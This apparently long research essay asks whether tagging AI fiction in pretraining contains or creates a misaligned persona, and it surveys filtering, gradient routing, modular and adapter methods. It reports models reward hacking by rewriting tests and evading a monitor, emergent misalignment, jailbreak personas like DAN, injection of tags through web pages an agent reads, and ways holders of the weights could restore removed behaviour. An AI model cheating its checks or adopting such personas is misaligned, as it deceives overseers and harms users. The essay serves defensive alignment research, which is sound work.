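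At each step, the network gives every token k in its vocabulary a score, zₖ, which the sampling software converts into a probability. To block the tag, the software sets its probability to zero and divides the rest among the other tokens:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over every token j except the tag

Korbak and colleagues blocked their bad token this way. The software could also check the tag's probability before blocking it and treat a sudden rise as a warning, much as Maini and colleagues' decoding method does.

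Developers can easily overlook a token left over from pretraining. In *little bobby endoftext*, Carlini describes a chatbot bug involving the token that marks the end of a document. He guessed that the software stopped the reply at the token that ends a conversation but ignored the older end-of-document token, which the base model still recognised.

A model can still spell out the tag's name in ordinary tokens when the reserved token's identifier is blocked. If an agent writes that name into a file and reads the file later, a permissive tokenizer will turn it into the reserved token, so the block needs a tokenizer defence as well. The model can also still describe the labelled context in other words, as the quarantine models did when they made up names for their special mode.

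### People who run the weights

None of these defences stops someone who has downloaded the model. The tokenizer and the sampling software are separate from the network, and that person can edit or replace both, or give the network the tag's identifier or embedding directly. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* excludes this kind of access from the settings in which its token is meant to help.

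A tag adds little for an attacker who has the model's weights, because they could fine-tune the model to misbehave without one. O'Brien and colleagues did this to a 120-billion-parameter model with 18,447 conversations of bad advice, and Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked a hidden ability by fine-tuning on a single example.

The tag makes the behaviour easier for everyone else to bring out. Fine-tuning requires training data, some skill and, for a large model, much more computing power than running it does. Supplying a tag requires one extra token, and the user can switch the behaviour on and off between messages. If the tag brings out many bad traits together, as a reader of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* feared, the user doesn't have to know how to ask for each one. Role-play is just as easy, though, so the added risk depends on how much more reliable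 the tag is than a good role-play prompt.

The fine-tuning reply also does not cover people who never meant to misuse the model. Fine-tuning changes only the attacker's copy, but a tag is present in every copy. If a company runs an open model with a permissive tokenizer, a stranger who cannot fine-tune the company's model could still trigger the tag from a web page that the company's agent reads.

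### Removing the token before release

A developer could try to avoid this by deleting the tag's embedding from the released model, or by overwriting it with random numbers or an average of the other embeddings. The tag's identifier would then no longer map to the vector the network learned to recognise. When Korbak and colleagues added new tokens to an already trained model, they initially set their embeddings close to the average. Performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, which suggests that a new token isn't useful until the network has learned what it means.

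Deleting the embedding leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including whatever it learned to do in response to that embedding. An ordinary token with a similar embedding might still produce some of the effect, as it did with Llama's chat markers. But in Qwen3-8B, the nearest ordinary embedding worked no better than splitting the marker, so the result would probably vary between models.

Someone could also try to rebuild the missing vector by training a single new embedding, as Hewitt and colleagues did for their invented words. This would require examples of the behaviour and some skill, so deletion would at least remove the tag's main advantage over fine-tuning. The developer should also check the part of the network that scores possible next tokens, because in some models it has a separate vector for each token, and the tag's vector there could give clues to the deleted embedding.

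Deleting the token would probably not change how well words close to the tag work, because they never used its embedding. In the quarantine experiment, such words had no measurable effect before the risky fine-tuning. A prompt written like one of the tagged stories might still work. To look for such prompts, the developer could keep a private copy of the model with the token intact, compare internal states as described earlier, and then try the closest matches on the version meant for release.

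## Whether conditioning creates a persona or contains one

Blocking or deleting a fiction tag is worthwhile only if the tag does something that an ordinary prompt can't. Large models are trained on text about HAL 9000 whether or not that text is labelled, and they can write his lines on request. A label might only limit when such a character appears, or it might make the character more coherent or easier to elicit.

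### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is containment, in which the model learns to play bad AIs from the stories themselves and the tag restricts when it plays them. If so, a model trained on tagged stories should behave better by default than one trained on the same stories without tags. Supplying the tag should bring out about as much misbehaviour as a good role-play prompt brings out of the untagged model.

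Bad traits are scattered across many texts, and the gathering hypothesis is that a shared tag might join them into one character. A model may learn deceit from one novel and a fear of being switched off from another, and an untagged model can show either trait when prompted for it. If the same tag precedes both novels, the model might learn to treat the traits as belonging together. The tag would then elicit the whole set at once, including traits the user never thought to request, and so would elicit more than any single role-play prompt could from the untagged model.

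The strongest claim is that training with the label creates a persona the model would not otherwise have had. If so, no prompt of any length would elicit that persona from a model trained without the label, and researchers would find no sign of the persona inside that model. This is hard to believe for a fiction tag, because both models train on the same stories and the tag adds almost nothing to them. It is easier to believe for the quarantine token, which came with hundreds of thousands of new documents.

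A shared tag would also not be enough to gather traits from different stories into one persona. A tag on all AI fiction would cover murderous computers, loyal robots and many comic ones. A model that only reproduced this variety would play a different character each time. It would have gathered a persona only if traits from separate stories appeared together in one character more often than they do in the stories.

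### The Waluigi argument

The best-known reason to worry about gathering is the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) claimed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property.

The argument treats a model as assigning probabilities to many possible sources of the text it has to continue. In Nardo's example, the prompt has a chatbot called Bob declare that he hates croissants. A sincere croissant-hater would say this, but so would someone who secretly loves croissants and lives under a government that bans them. The prompt makes both characters more probable, and the model's predictions mix the two. Nardo calls the sincere one a luigi and the pretender a waluigi.

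Patterns in ordinary text make the pretender fairly likely. People tend to write down rules where someone breaks them, so a forum notice banning talk of pink elephants suggests that users have been talking about them. Stories also pair heroes with their opposites, so a reader who meets the kind, dog-loving couple at the start of *101 Dalmatians* can guess that the villain will be cruel to dogs.

Nardo's third reason is about the length of descriptions. Let K(c) be the number of bits in the shortest description of a character c. Most of those bits specify which traits matter, such as politeness or deceitfulness. Very few specify whether the character has a lot or a little of each. A description of the good character therefore contains nearly everything needed to describe the bad one:

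K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

As an invented example, suppose a character has ten traits, each from a list of about a thousand. Specifying each trait takes 10 bits, plus one for its direction, so the whole character takes 110 bits. Given the good character, an instruction to reverse every trait might take only 3 more bits. Nardo prefers to measure complexity by the model's own probabilities, as −log₂ P(c). On that scale, a 110-bit character has a probability of 1 in 2¹¹⁰, and a character that takes 3 more bits is one-eighth as likely.

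Nardo also conjectured that conversations tend to end with the waluigi in place, because a single rude reply rules out a character who is always polite, while someone pretending to be polite could give either kind of reply. Nardo's evidence was Microsoft's Sydney, which turned hostile in published conversations and, according to Nardo, never turned back.

A reader answered with a calculation in which a luigi always outputs A, a waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so the chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50%, not 100%. Another reader pointed out that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If that limit is the last ten outputs, the waluigi's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, and a long enough conversation will produce a B. Nardo then conceded that the change was not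 inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. The argument from limited text also weakens as the limit grows. With a limit of a hundred outputs, the minimum probability drops below 1 in 10³⁰.

The step about descriptions has problems too. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023), a reply to Nardo, points out that most characters have no exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a satanist, an atheist or a scientist. The reply also distinguishes how likely a waluigi is to appear from how effective it is at causing harm, since a model could often become a villain but an ineffective one. It predicts no effect for simple traits such as kindness, because a model trained on web text has already learned what "unkind" means, and training it to be kind doesn't make unkindness easier to describe.

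Fictional AIs are a similar case. HAL 9000 is already in the training data, with his name and dialogue, so a user doesn't need to reach him by inverting the assistant's traits. The argument is stronger for an elaborate assistant persona whose exact opposite nobody has written about.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts the Waluigi effect in mathematical terms. It treats a model's output distribution as a combination of distributions from several personas and examines how these change under a constraint on the whole. In the simplest case, if the total stays fixed and one part becomes kinder, another must become less kind. Ordinary safety training is meant to change the total, but labelling keeps it fixed. In the earlier worked example, bad acts occurred in 23% of AI scenes both before and after tagging. With perfect tagging, they occurred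 in 50% of tagged scenes and 5% of untagged ones. The behaviour became more concentrated under the tag but was no worse than in the stories, as expected under containment.

### Whether the effect is real

The comment on Turner's post about bundled traits applied this argument to a token that would name the *good* AI persona. The commenter feared that a jailbreak might push the model into acting as that persona's opposite, with all the bad behaviours arriving "in a single package", but allowed that the effect might be negligible. In reply, someone asked for empirical evidence that the Waluigi effect exists, beyond the fact that jailbreaks work.

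Jailbreaks are weak evidence that training a model to be good makes the opposite persona easier to summon. Nardo describes DAN as the perfect waluigi to ChatGPT's training, but DAN's success does not show that the training had this effect. Showing that would require comparing models with more and less training in being good.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without safety training. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance made both versions broadly misaligned to a similar degree. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the version without safety training became more misaligned. If defining a safe assistant made its opposite easier to elicit, the safety-trained versions should have become misaligned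 more readily. The comparison is imperfect because the versions without safety training had still been trained to be helpful assistants.

One detail does fit Nardo's account. After the reinforcement learning, the models sometimes named a persona other than ChatGPT in their written reasoning, including DAN, a "bad boy" and "AntiGPT". A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples would. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

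### What researchers have found inside models

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the GPT-4o feature that Marks and colleagues cited in support of their account. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on pretraining text and got 2.1 million features. They then measured each feature's average activity on 44 questions, before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.

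The researchers tested which of these features affected behaviour by strengthening them in the original model and weakening them in the misaligned ones, while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or fewer. Ten had strong effects. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

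The persona's representation existed before the bad fine-tuning, which supports the view that the model already contained the persona rather than that the training created it. The persona vectors that appeared in OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its pretraining support the same view. But an autoencoder trained on pretraining text can describe a model only in terms of features found in that text, so it could easily have missed anything new that fine-tuning also built.

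Jailbreak prompts that asked the model to adopt a persona also activated the toxic persona feature, and did so more strongly than other jailbreak prompts. This raises the question of whether a trained trigger activates the same feature.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. For each of three characters (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up), the researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 examples with a short trigger before the question and an answer in character. Another 500 examples had the same questions, no trigger and normal answers. The models then showed the trait strongly after the trigger and hardly at all without it. In models trained on a bad character, prompts that matched the character's outlook also brought out the trait, even without role-play wording or an explicit request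 for something unsafe. The researchers found that the triggers, these prompts and emergent misalignment involved overlapping internal representations.

The overlap is an association, and the models had learned these characters through fine-tuning. The overlap suggests that a trigger and a prompt can lead to the same persona, but not that the persona existed before training. The same researchers found that training on an evil character caused far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from incorrect advice alone, so the contrast may not hold in larger models. If it does hold, stories would be an effective way to teach a persona, since a novel shows one character behaving consistently for hundreds of pages.

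Stronger evidence about mechanism comes from a harmless trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied English-French models in which certain words make an English text continue in another language, up to 99% of the time. The triggers used the models' existing components for handling languages rather than a separate hidden circuit. Removing selected features suppressed the switch, and activating features associated with the trigger changed the language in which the models continued ordinary prompts, mainly when the target was French. Because these experiments altered the network directly, they show cause and not just association. But a bilingual model already has French, and it is disputed whether a model already has a persona, such as a murderous computer, in the same sense.

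A prompt can share some internal activity with a trigger without setting off the behaviour. The role-play prompts that *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* linked to the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger did not activate the backdoor. By contrast, Kwon and colleagues found that internal similarity predicted the return of a trait quite well after inoculation prompting. The results may differ because of how sharply training separated the trigger from everything else.

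Minder and colleagues cite several studies that represent personas as directions in a network's activity. One such direction, the assistant axis, tracks how close a model is to its default assistant persona. Nobody appears to have measured activity along these directions with a fiction tag in the input. Such measurements could help distinguish a model that is only writing a villain's lines from one that has dropped the assistant persona.

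### Giving the assistant a persona of its own

If the danger is that the assistant identifies with bad AIs, a developer could change its persona instead of removing the stories. In a discussion of the *Alignment Pretraining* results, one of the researchers suggested keeping all the information about AI in the training data but tying the assistant to a completely unrelated persona. The model would still learn about Sydney and HAL 9000, but the assistant would have no reason to identify with them. A reader agreed that this should work in theory but expected the model's existing picture of AIs to influence the assistant anyway. The reader also thought it would waste the examples on the web of well-behaved models such as Claude 3 Opus.

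Tice and colleagues tried to create such a persona in their special-token experiment. They used stories from the Hyperstition project, which generated about 40,000 of them, each roughly 10,000 words long, in settings such as ancient Egypt and Song-dynasty China. *Special Persona Training*, the project's description of the stories, explains that in each one an angelic being helps people while following three principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The stories use a placeholder for the being's name so that researchers can substitute any symbol.

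Writing the stories accidentally illustrated Nardo's point about heroes and villains. The stories were meant to define a good character, but the project had trouble with principles such as avoiding racism and reducing existential risk, because the obvious antagonists were that character's opposites, a very racist man and a "Doctor Apocalypse".

Tice and colleagues trained a model on 28,872 of these stories, about 346 million tokens. It did somewhat better than the unfiltered model, but its training data had also been filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Filtering alone had cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%, so it could account for some or all of the improvement. Comparing the model with one trained only with filtering would better test what the token contributed.

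The stories also had less effect than the synthetic documents, which describe an AI's behaviour much more directly. According to Hyperstition's account, the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but needed more repetition to train a model well, and telling a deployed model that it is an angel might confuse it about what it is.

In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, published in August 2026, Minder and colleagues put the good persona into ordinary documents instead of stories. They selected about 51 million documents, a tenth of the total, with equal amounts of harmful and benign text. They inserted a reserved token standing for the assistant at a random point in each document, along with a short comment in the assistant's voice, such as a judgment on what the document had just described. The comments averaged 53 tokens and followed a written constitution. They trained the model to predict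 the documents and comments, but not the reserved token.

Post-training then had to connect the chat assistant to this persona, a step the researchers call persona binding. The benefit in moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the persona's manner. Using the same reserved token in the chat format made little difference, so in this experiment the link between pretraining and the finished assistant depended mostly on the content of the text.

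The researchers also tested whether the assistant had inherited anything from pretraining. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for it. The model still cited the missing article at an average of 21% of its usual rate. A model without the persona pretraining never did, because it had not been trained on any text about the article. Training can therefore create a persona with values that the rest of the data did not supply, at least when tens of millions of passages are written for it.

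These models also test the Waluigi argument, because their good persona is much more sharply defined than usual. On average across eight benchmarks, one of which used DAN role-plays, the persona-trained models resisted jailbreaks better than the others, although Nardo's reasoning suggests that role-play attacks should have become easier. But when the researchers changed the assistant's token at test time, or removed the internal direction associated with refusal, every model became easy to jailbreak, and the persona-trained ones showed the largest drop in resistance. The researchers suggest that better alignment may give a model a sharper representation of harmful behaviour, which an attacker can exploit. That is close to Nardo's idea, but the attacks did not turn the good persona into its opposite, since their models' choices in moral dilemmas deteriorated much less than their refusals.

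### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a model trained with a fiction tag to one trained on the same stories without it. A developer could do this by training two models from scratch on identical documents in the same order, adding the tag before every fictional depiction of AI for only one of them. Both would then get the same post-training, without the tag. A third model, trained with the same number of tags on randomly chosen stories of all kinds, would show how much of any effect comes from the unfamiliar token itself rather than from what it marks. Each version would need several training runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

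Researchers would test the tagged model with its tag and the untagged model with the best role-play prompt they could find. They should search for that prompt on one set of tasks and measure its effect on another, or luck will make the prompt look better than it is. They should also test the tag and role-play together, since an attacker could combine them. The tasks would be ordinary, such as managing someone's email, and the researchers would score several bad traits separately.

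If the tag produces the persona no better than the role-play prompt does, containment is enough to explain the result. If the tag gathers existing traits into a persona, the untagged model should be able to display each trait separately, but no single prompt should bring them all out together. Creation would be harder to establish, because failing to find a prompt that brings out a trait does not prove that none exists.

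*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested whether prompting could produce the same changes as training, such as a greater expectation of negative treatment. The prompts were a one-sentence statement, a description of a persona, and that description with 16 examples. A prompt reproduced the effect in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and training data, so prompting could also produce most of what training had made the default. The same series of increasingly detailed prompts would suit a test of a fiction tag, and the two failures show that such a test can have a negative result.

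Even a tag that beats every role-play prompt might be worth having if it makes the model safer the rest of the time. The following rates of harmful behaviour are purely illustrative:

| Situation | Untagged model | Tagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Best role-play prompt | 30% | 25% |
| Tag supplied | (no tag exists) | 60% |

Suppose that 1% of a million conversations involve an attacker who uses the most effective method available. The untagged model behaves harmfully in 19,800 ordinary conversations and 3,000 attacks, a total of 22,800. The tagged model does so in 4,950 ordinary conversations and 6,000 attacks, a total of 10,950. Tagging therefore cuts the total by about half but doubles the number of successful attacks. If the developer blocks the tag, attackers have to use role-play instead, and the total drops to 7,450.

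In general, let d be the rate of harm in ordinary conversations and a the rate under the best attack, with U for the untagged model and T for the tagged one. If attackers account for a share q of conversations, tagging reduces the total number of harmful conversations when

(1 − q)(d_U − d_T) > q(a_T − a_U)

With the rates above and the tag unblocked, this holds as long as q is below about 4.8%. But the formula counts every harmful conversation equally, and someone who deliberately seeks out a murderous computer probably intends more harm than someone who encounters one by accident. With attackers at 1%, the untagged model becomes the safer choice once a successful attack does about five times as much damage as an accidental failure.

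## Training methods that weaken or avoid the trigger

A fiction tag affects only when a model plays a murderous computer, so the model keeps the ability to play one. Diluting the trigger, adding clean contrast examples and blocking the tag's identifier make that ability harder to trigger but don't remove it. A developer could instead keep the model from learning the ability, or train it into one part of the network and delete that part before release.

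### Leaving the text out

A year before the quarantine experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long filtering keeps a model ignorant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to withhold biology that might help someone make a weapon. A language model extracted technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, and the stricter of two filters deleted any training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, including much harmless science, but did not noticeably affect unrelated abilities.

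The researchers then tested whether someone who had downloaded the models could fine-tune them to acquire the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. Anthropic has also reported that filtering reduced a model's harmful knowledge without degrading its other capabilities.

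Someone with the weights could fine-tune for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be getting good data, because the collection that supplied their biology documents and test questions cost over $200,000. Data for a persona is much cheaper. Betley and colleagues gave a model Hitler's persona by training it on 90 short questions and answers, mixed with ordinary examples.

Filtering also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. A character is probably even easier to supply, since a few sentences can describe one.

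Deleting whole documents is also imprecise, because a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. The researchers then either replaced those tokens with a placeholder (removal) or left them visible to the model but did not train it to predict them (loss masking).

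With removal, the largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Restoring medical performance through fine-tuning took 13 times as much text after removal as after a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It took 3 times as much after loss masking and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The main drawback was that the models became slightly worse at biology, which borders on medicine.

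Loss masking suggests a compromise for stories about AI. The model could be trained to predict what the narrator or a critic says about a murderous computer's lines, with the lines themselves included only as context. Nobody appears to have tried this. The faster relearning after loss masking suggests that a model still learns something from masked text, so it would probably retain some of the character.

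### Ignorance of misalignment

A model that has never read about bad AIs might be worse at recognising bad behaviour, including its own. Rathi and Radford found little sign of this problem in medicine. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its refusals did not noticeably spread to other questions. Their explanation is that the model only has to notice unfamiliar words, not understand them. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

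That shortcut wouldn't work for deceit, because a scene where an AI lies to its operators uses ordinary words that appear in thousands of other places in the training data. A model trained without such scenes might detect that the situation is unusual but still be unable to identify which of the AI's options people would object to.

In a discussion of the filtered models that Tice and colleagues trained, a reader used reward hacking to illustrate a risk of filtering. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it during reinforcement learning. But if the model stumbles on it anyway and earns a reward, it has no context for what it did, so the lesson may generalise in worse ways, and the model is less likely to correct itself. One of the researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering, mainly out of concern that a filtered model would understand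 AI poorly and so be less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers.

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs avoids part of this drawback, and it lowered misalignment much more than filtering did. In many of these documents, the AI considers the misaligned action and explains its appeal before choosing the aligned one, so the model still learns what can make such actions tempting.

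In an early write-up of the same experiment, the researchers also reported fine-tuning the finished models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and programming questions. This reversed most of the improvement from post-training in the unfiltered model and the one with misalignment documents, while misalignment rates fell in the filtered model and the one with alignment documents. These results are preliminary and cover only harmless fine-tuning.

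### Training material into parts that can go

Gradient routing, one of the remedies on Turner's list, makes selected training data update only selected parameters, which the developer can later set to zero. In an early test, *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied this to 20 words related to virology in a 700-million-parameter model. After the researchers zeroed the selected parameters and did some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error rose by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general text. Error on hazardous biology rose even when the researchers excluded the 20 words from the measurement, so the zeroed parameters had held knowledge of the subject beyond the labelled words.

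*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method that treats text in three ways. Here θ_F denotes the parameters meant for deletion and θ_R the rest.

- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but only θ_F changes.
- On text labelled as safe, θ_F is switched off and only θ_R changes.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and both can change.

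After training, the developer sets θ_F to zero. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, θ_F covered one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other units in each layer. The table shows how much biology text it took to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
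| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Localising biology, then deleting it | 92 million |

Localisation was as durable as the broadest filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The model needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

Localisation also works when some labels are missing, which is a weak point of both filtering and tagging. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted θ_F, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once labelled text has trained θ_F to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes θ_F too. If AI fiction worked the same way, most of what a model learned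 from unlabelled stories would be deleted along with θ_F, whereas with a fiction tag, unlabelled stories weaken the boundary.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own module. The output of each modified layer is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, which is always on, and every other Eᵢ is a small module for one subject. The switch mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, a virology paper always updated the virology module but updated the core only about half the time. The other modules covered cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

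One training run produced a network that could replace five separately filtered models, using about a fifth of the training compute. With modules switched off, the network resisted a small fine-tuning attack (about half a million tokens) roughly as well as the filtered models did. The same pattern appeared in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

When half the labels were missing, the modular network did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 against the filtered model's 0.85 (lower is better). The score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the restricted text equally well. Even good removal doesn't bring it close to zero, probably because general knowledge of English helps a lot in predicting a virology paper.

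*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move an existing model's hazardous knowledge into removable experts, the specialised sub-networks that many large models contain. Only the removable experts learn from hazardous text, and the network can't use them on general text. The other experts then gradually lose their hazardous knowledge.

### Deleting parameters and withholding a token

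If a developer withholds a fiction tag or deletes its embedding, the rest of the network is unchanged. Anyone who has the model's weights can still run it on tagged input once they find the tag or rebuild its embedding.

Localisation changes θ itself. The released model computes f(x; θ_R) without the removed parameters θ_F, so no prompt x can restore the part of the behaviour that depended on θ_F. An attacker has to replace those parameters through training. However, the model still has whatever leaked into θ_R, and users can still supply anything they can describe in the prompt.

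The developer may also keep the complete version for trusted users. For anyone who runs that version, the module is a kind of trigger. When Roland and colleagues turned a module up from zero to full strength, the ability gradually returned. A chat user can't type a module into a message, which is an improvement on a reserved token, but someone who stole the complete weights would get both the module and the rest of the model.

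### Removing a behaviour

Those experiments removed knowledge. The closest evidence on removing behaviour comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), in which Ward, Hu and colleagues, including Turner, applied gradient routing to reward hacking in Qwen3-8B. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return a test with its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor caught one way of cheating and missed the others.

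The researchers added two sets of extra neurons to the network, one to keep and one to discard. Training on attempts the monitor flagged changed only the disposable set, while training on all other attempts changed both. With the disposable set switched off, they also trained the model on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

Penalising flagged attempts taught the model to switch to another way of cheating, which it used in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of its answers, but after the researchers deleted the disposable neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The routing was essential, because deleting the disposable neurons without first routing anything into them left a cheating rate of about 22%.

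In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions that included cheating, then used prompts designed to trigger it. After deletion, the model never cheated, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions. A developer would want this kind of result for a bad-AI persona, because it held even under prompts meant to trigger the behavior.

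Ward and colleagues used routing to prevent a model from picking up more of a behaviour during one late stage of training. The 8-billion-parameter model already cheated 4.7% of the time when that stage began, and the method isn't designed to remove habits a model already has. So a persona that comes from pretraining would need routing from the start of pretraining. Someone with the weights could presumably also teach the model to cheat again by repeating the training without routing, since the model trained that way learned to cheat in most of its answers.

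*Inoculation Adapters* also uses a removable component, but for a different purpose. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a network. The researchers first train one on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and keep it attached while training a second adapter on data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers remove the first adapter before deploying the model.

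In one set-up, the frozen adapter was trained on 5,000 ordinary conversations rewritten to be blatantly misaligned. The second adapter was then trained on dangerous extreme-sports advice in French, with the aim of teaching it the French but not the misalignment. The frozen adapter's training data doesn't need to resemble the second adapter's, so a developer could reuse one frozen adapter across tasks.

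The researchers tested for accidental triggers in three set-ups, using the four kinds of lookalike prompts that had brought the unwanted trait back after inoculation prompting. The plain adapter added none in any set-up. Two variants use learned gates to weaken the frozen adapter where it isn't needed. One had a few weak triggers in one set-up, and the other had clear triggers in two, though these were much weaker than after inoculation prompting.

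Handwritten prompts can miss triggers, so in two set-ups another model also searched for them through 20 conversations with each trained model. The researchers pooled the 50 most harmful prompts found for each model and tried them on all the models. On these prompts, the models trained with the plain adapter or the more successful gated one were no more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone.

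Across nine set-ups, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but it also suppressed some of the wanted trait, keeping less of it than inoculation prompting did. The gated variants kept more, so developers have to balance keeping wanted traits against avoiding accidental triggers. These results have wide margins of error. Adapters have a clearer advantage for traits that a prompt can't elicit, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, where inoculation prompting failed.

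None of this hinders someone who has the weights. They can use the method's first step as an attack by training an adapter on a few thousand misaligned examples and leaving it attached. With the developer's discarded adapter, they wouldn't need to train their own. That adapter might also work unusually well on that model. Even an adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced what the model learned, which suggests that training ties some behaviour to the adapter's presence.

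### Separating a persona from everything else

| Method | What researchers have tried to remove or suppress | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Hazardous biology; discussion and depictions of AI | 6.9 billion |
| Filtering tokens | Medicine | 1.8 billion |
| Localising during pretraining | Spanish, biology, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp, topics in children's stories | 5 billion |
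| Localising during later training | Reward hacking and similar shortcuts | 32 billion |
| Inoculation adapters | Capital letters, poetic style, a cipher, flattery, hate speech, emergent misalignment | 70 billion |

Of these methods, only document filtering has a published test on depictions of AI. The closest test of the other methods used children's stories. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model on stories sorted by topic and gave four topics their own modules. Switching off the module for stories about deadlines made the model about as bad at predicting them as a model that had never seen one, with scores of 0.61 and 0.65. A genre can therefore be fairly separable, at least in a tiny model. But a model that is bad at predicting stories about murderous computers might still be able to act like one.

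O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better for removing facts than tendencies, which would explain why it worked so well for biology when earlier work on toxic text had mixed results. In their view, precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them leaves a gap that the model can't fill by reasoning, whereas toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. Their own tests of models from *Safety Pretraining* fit this hypothesis, since filtering out harmful text did not consistently make those models more resistant to fine-tuning attacks.

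The filtered models that Tice and colleagues trained support the same view. They were the same size as the biology models and were trained on as much text. The biology models resisted 300 million tokens of directly relevant fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice was enough to make a filtered model misaligned, even though its training text had contained very little about AI. The contrast is large, although the two tests measure different things.

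Removing the facts about a fictional AI may not remove its tendencies. HAL 9000's name, ship and dialogue appear in a limited number of texts, so a developer could probably remove them much as they would remove information about virology. But his deceit and fear of being switched off resemble the behaviour of human characters in all kinds of novels. After such a removal, asking for HAL by name might produce nothing recognisable, while asking for a calm computer that lies to its crew might still produce nearly the same persona as before.

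Removing more than the names and plots would start to damage the assistant. It has to know that it is an AI, that people can shut it down and that an AI might deceive them, so deleting a module that held all of this would also remove useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap this much, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether post-training would preserve or erode the separation.

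The reward-hacking result is the best reason to think that a behaviour can sometimes be separated from the rest of a model. The unwanted behaviour in that case came mostly from one stage of training, and a monitor could identify some of the examples that taught it. A classifier can likewise find most stories about bad AIs, but it is unclear whether the persona comes mostly from those stories or from the rest of human writing. One test would be to route AI fiction into its own module throughout pretraining, delete the module, and then check whether role-play prompts and a small amount of harmful fine-tuning still bring out the persona.
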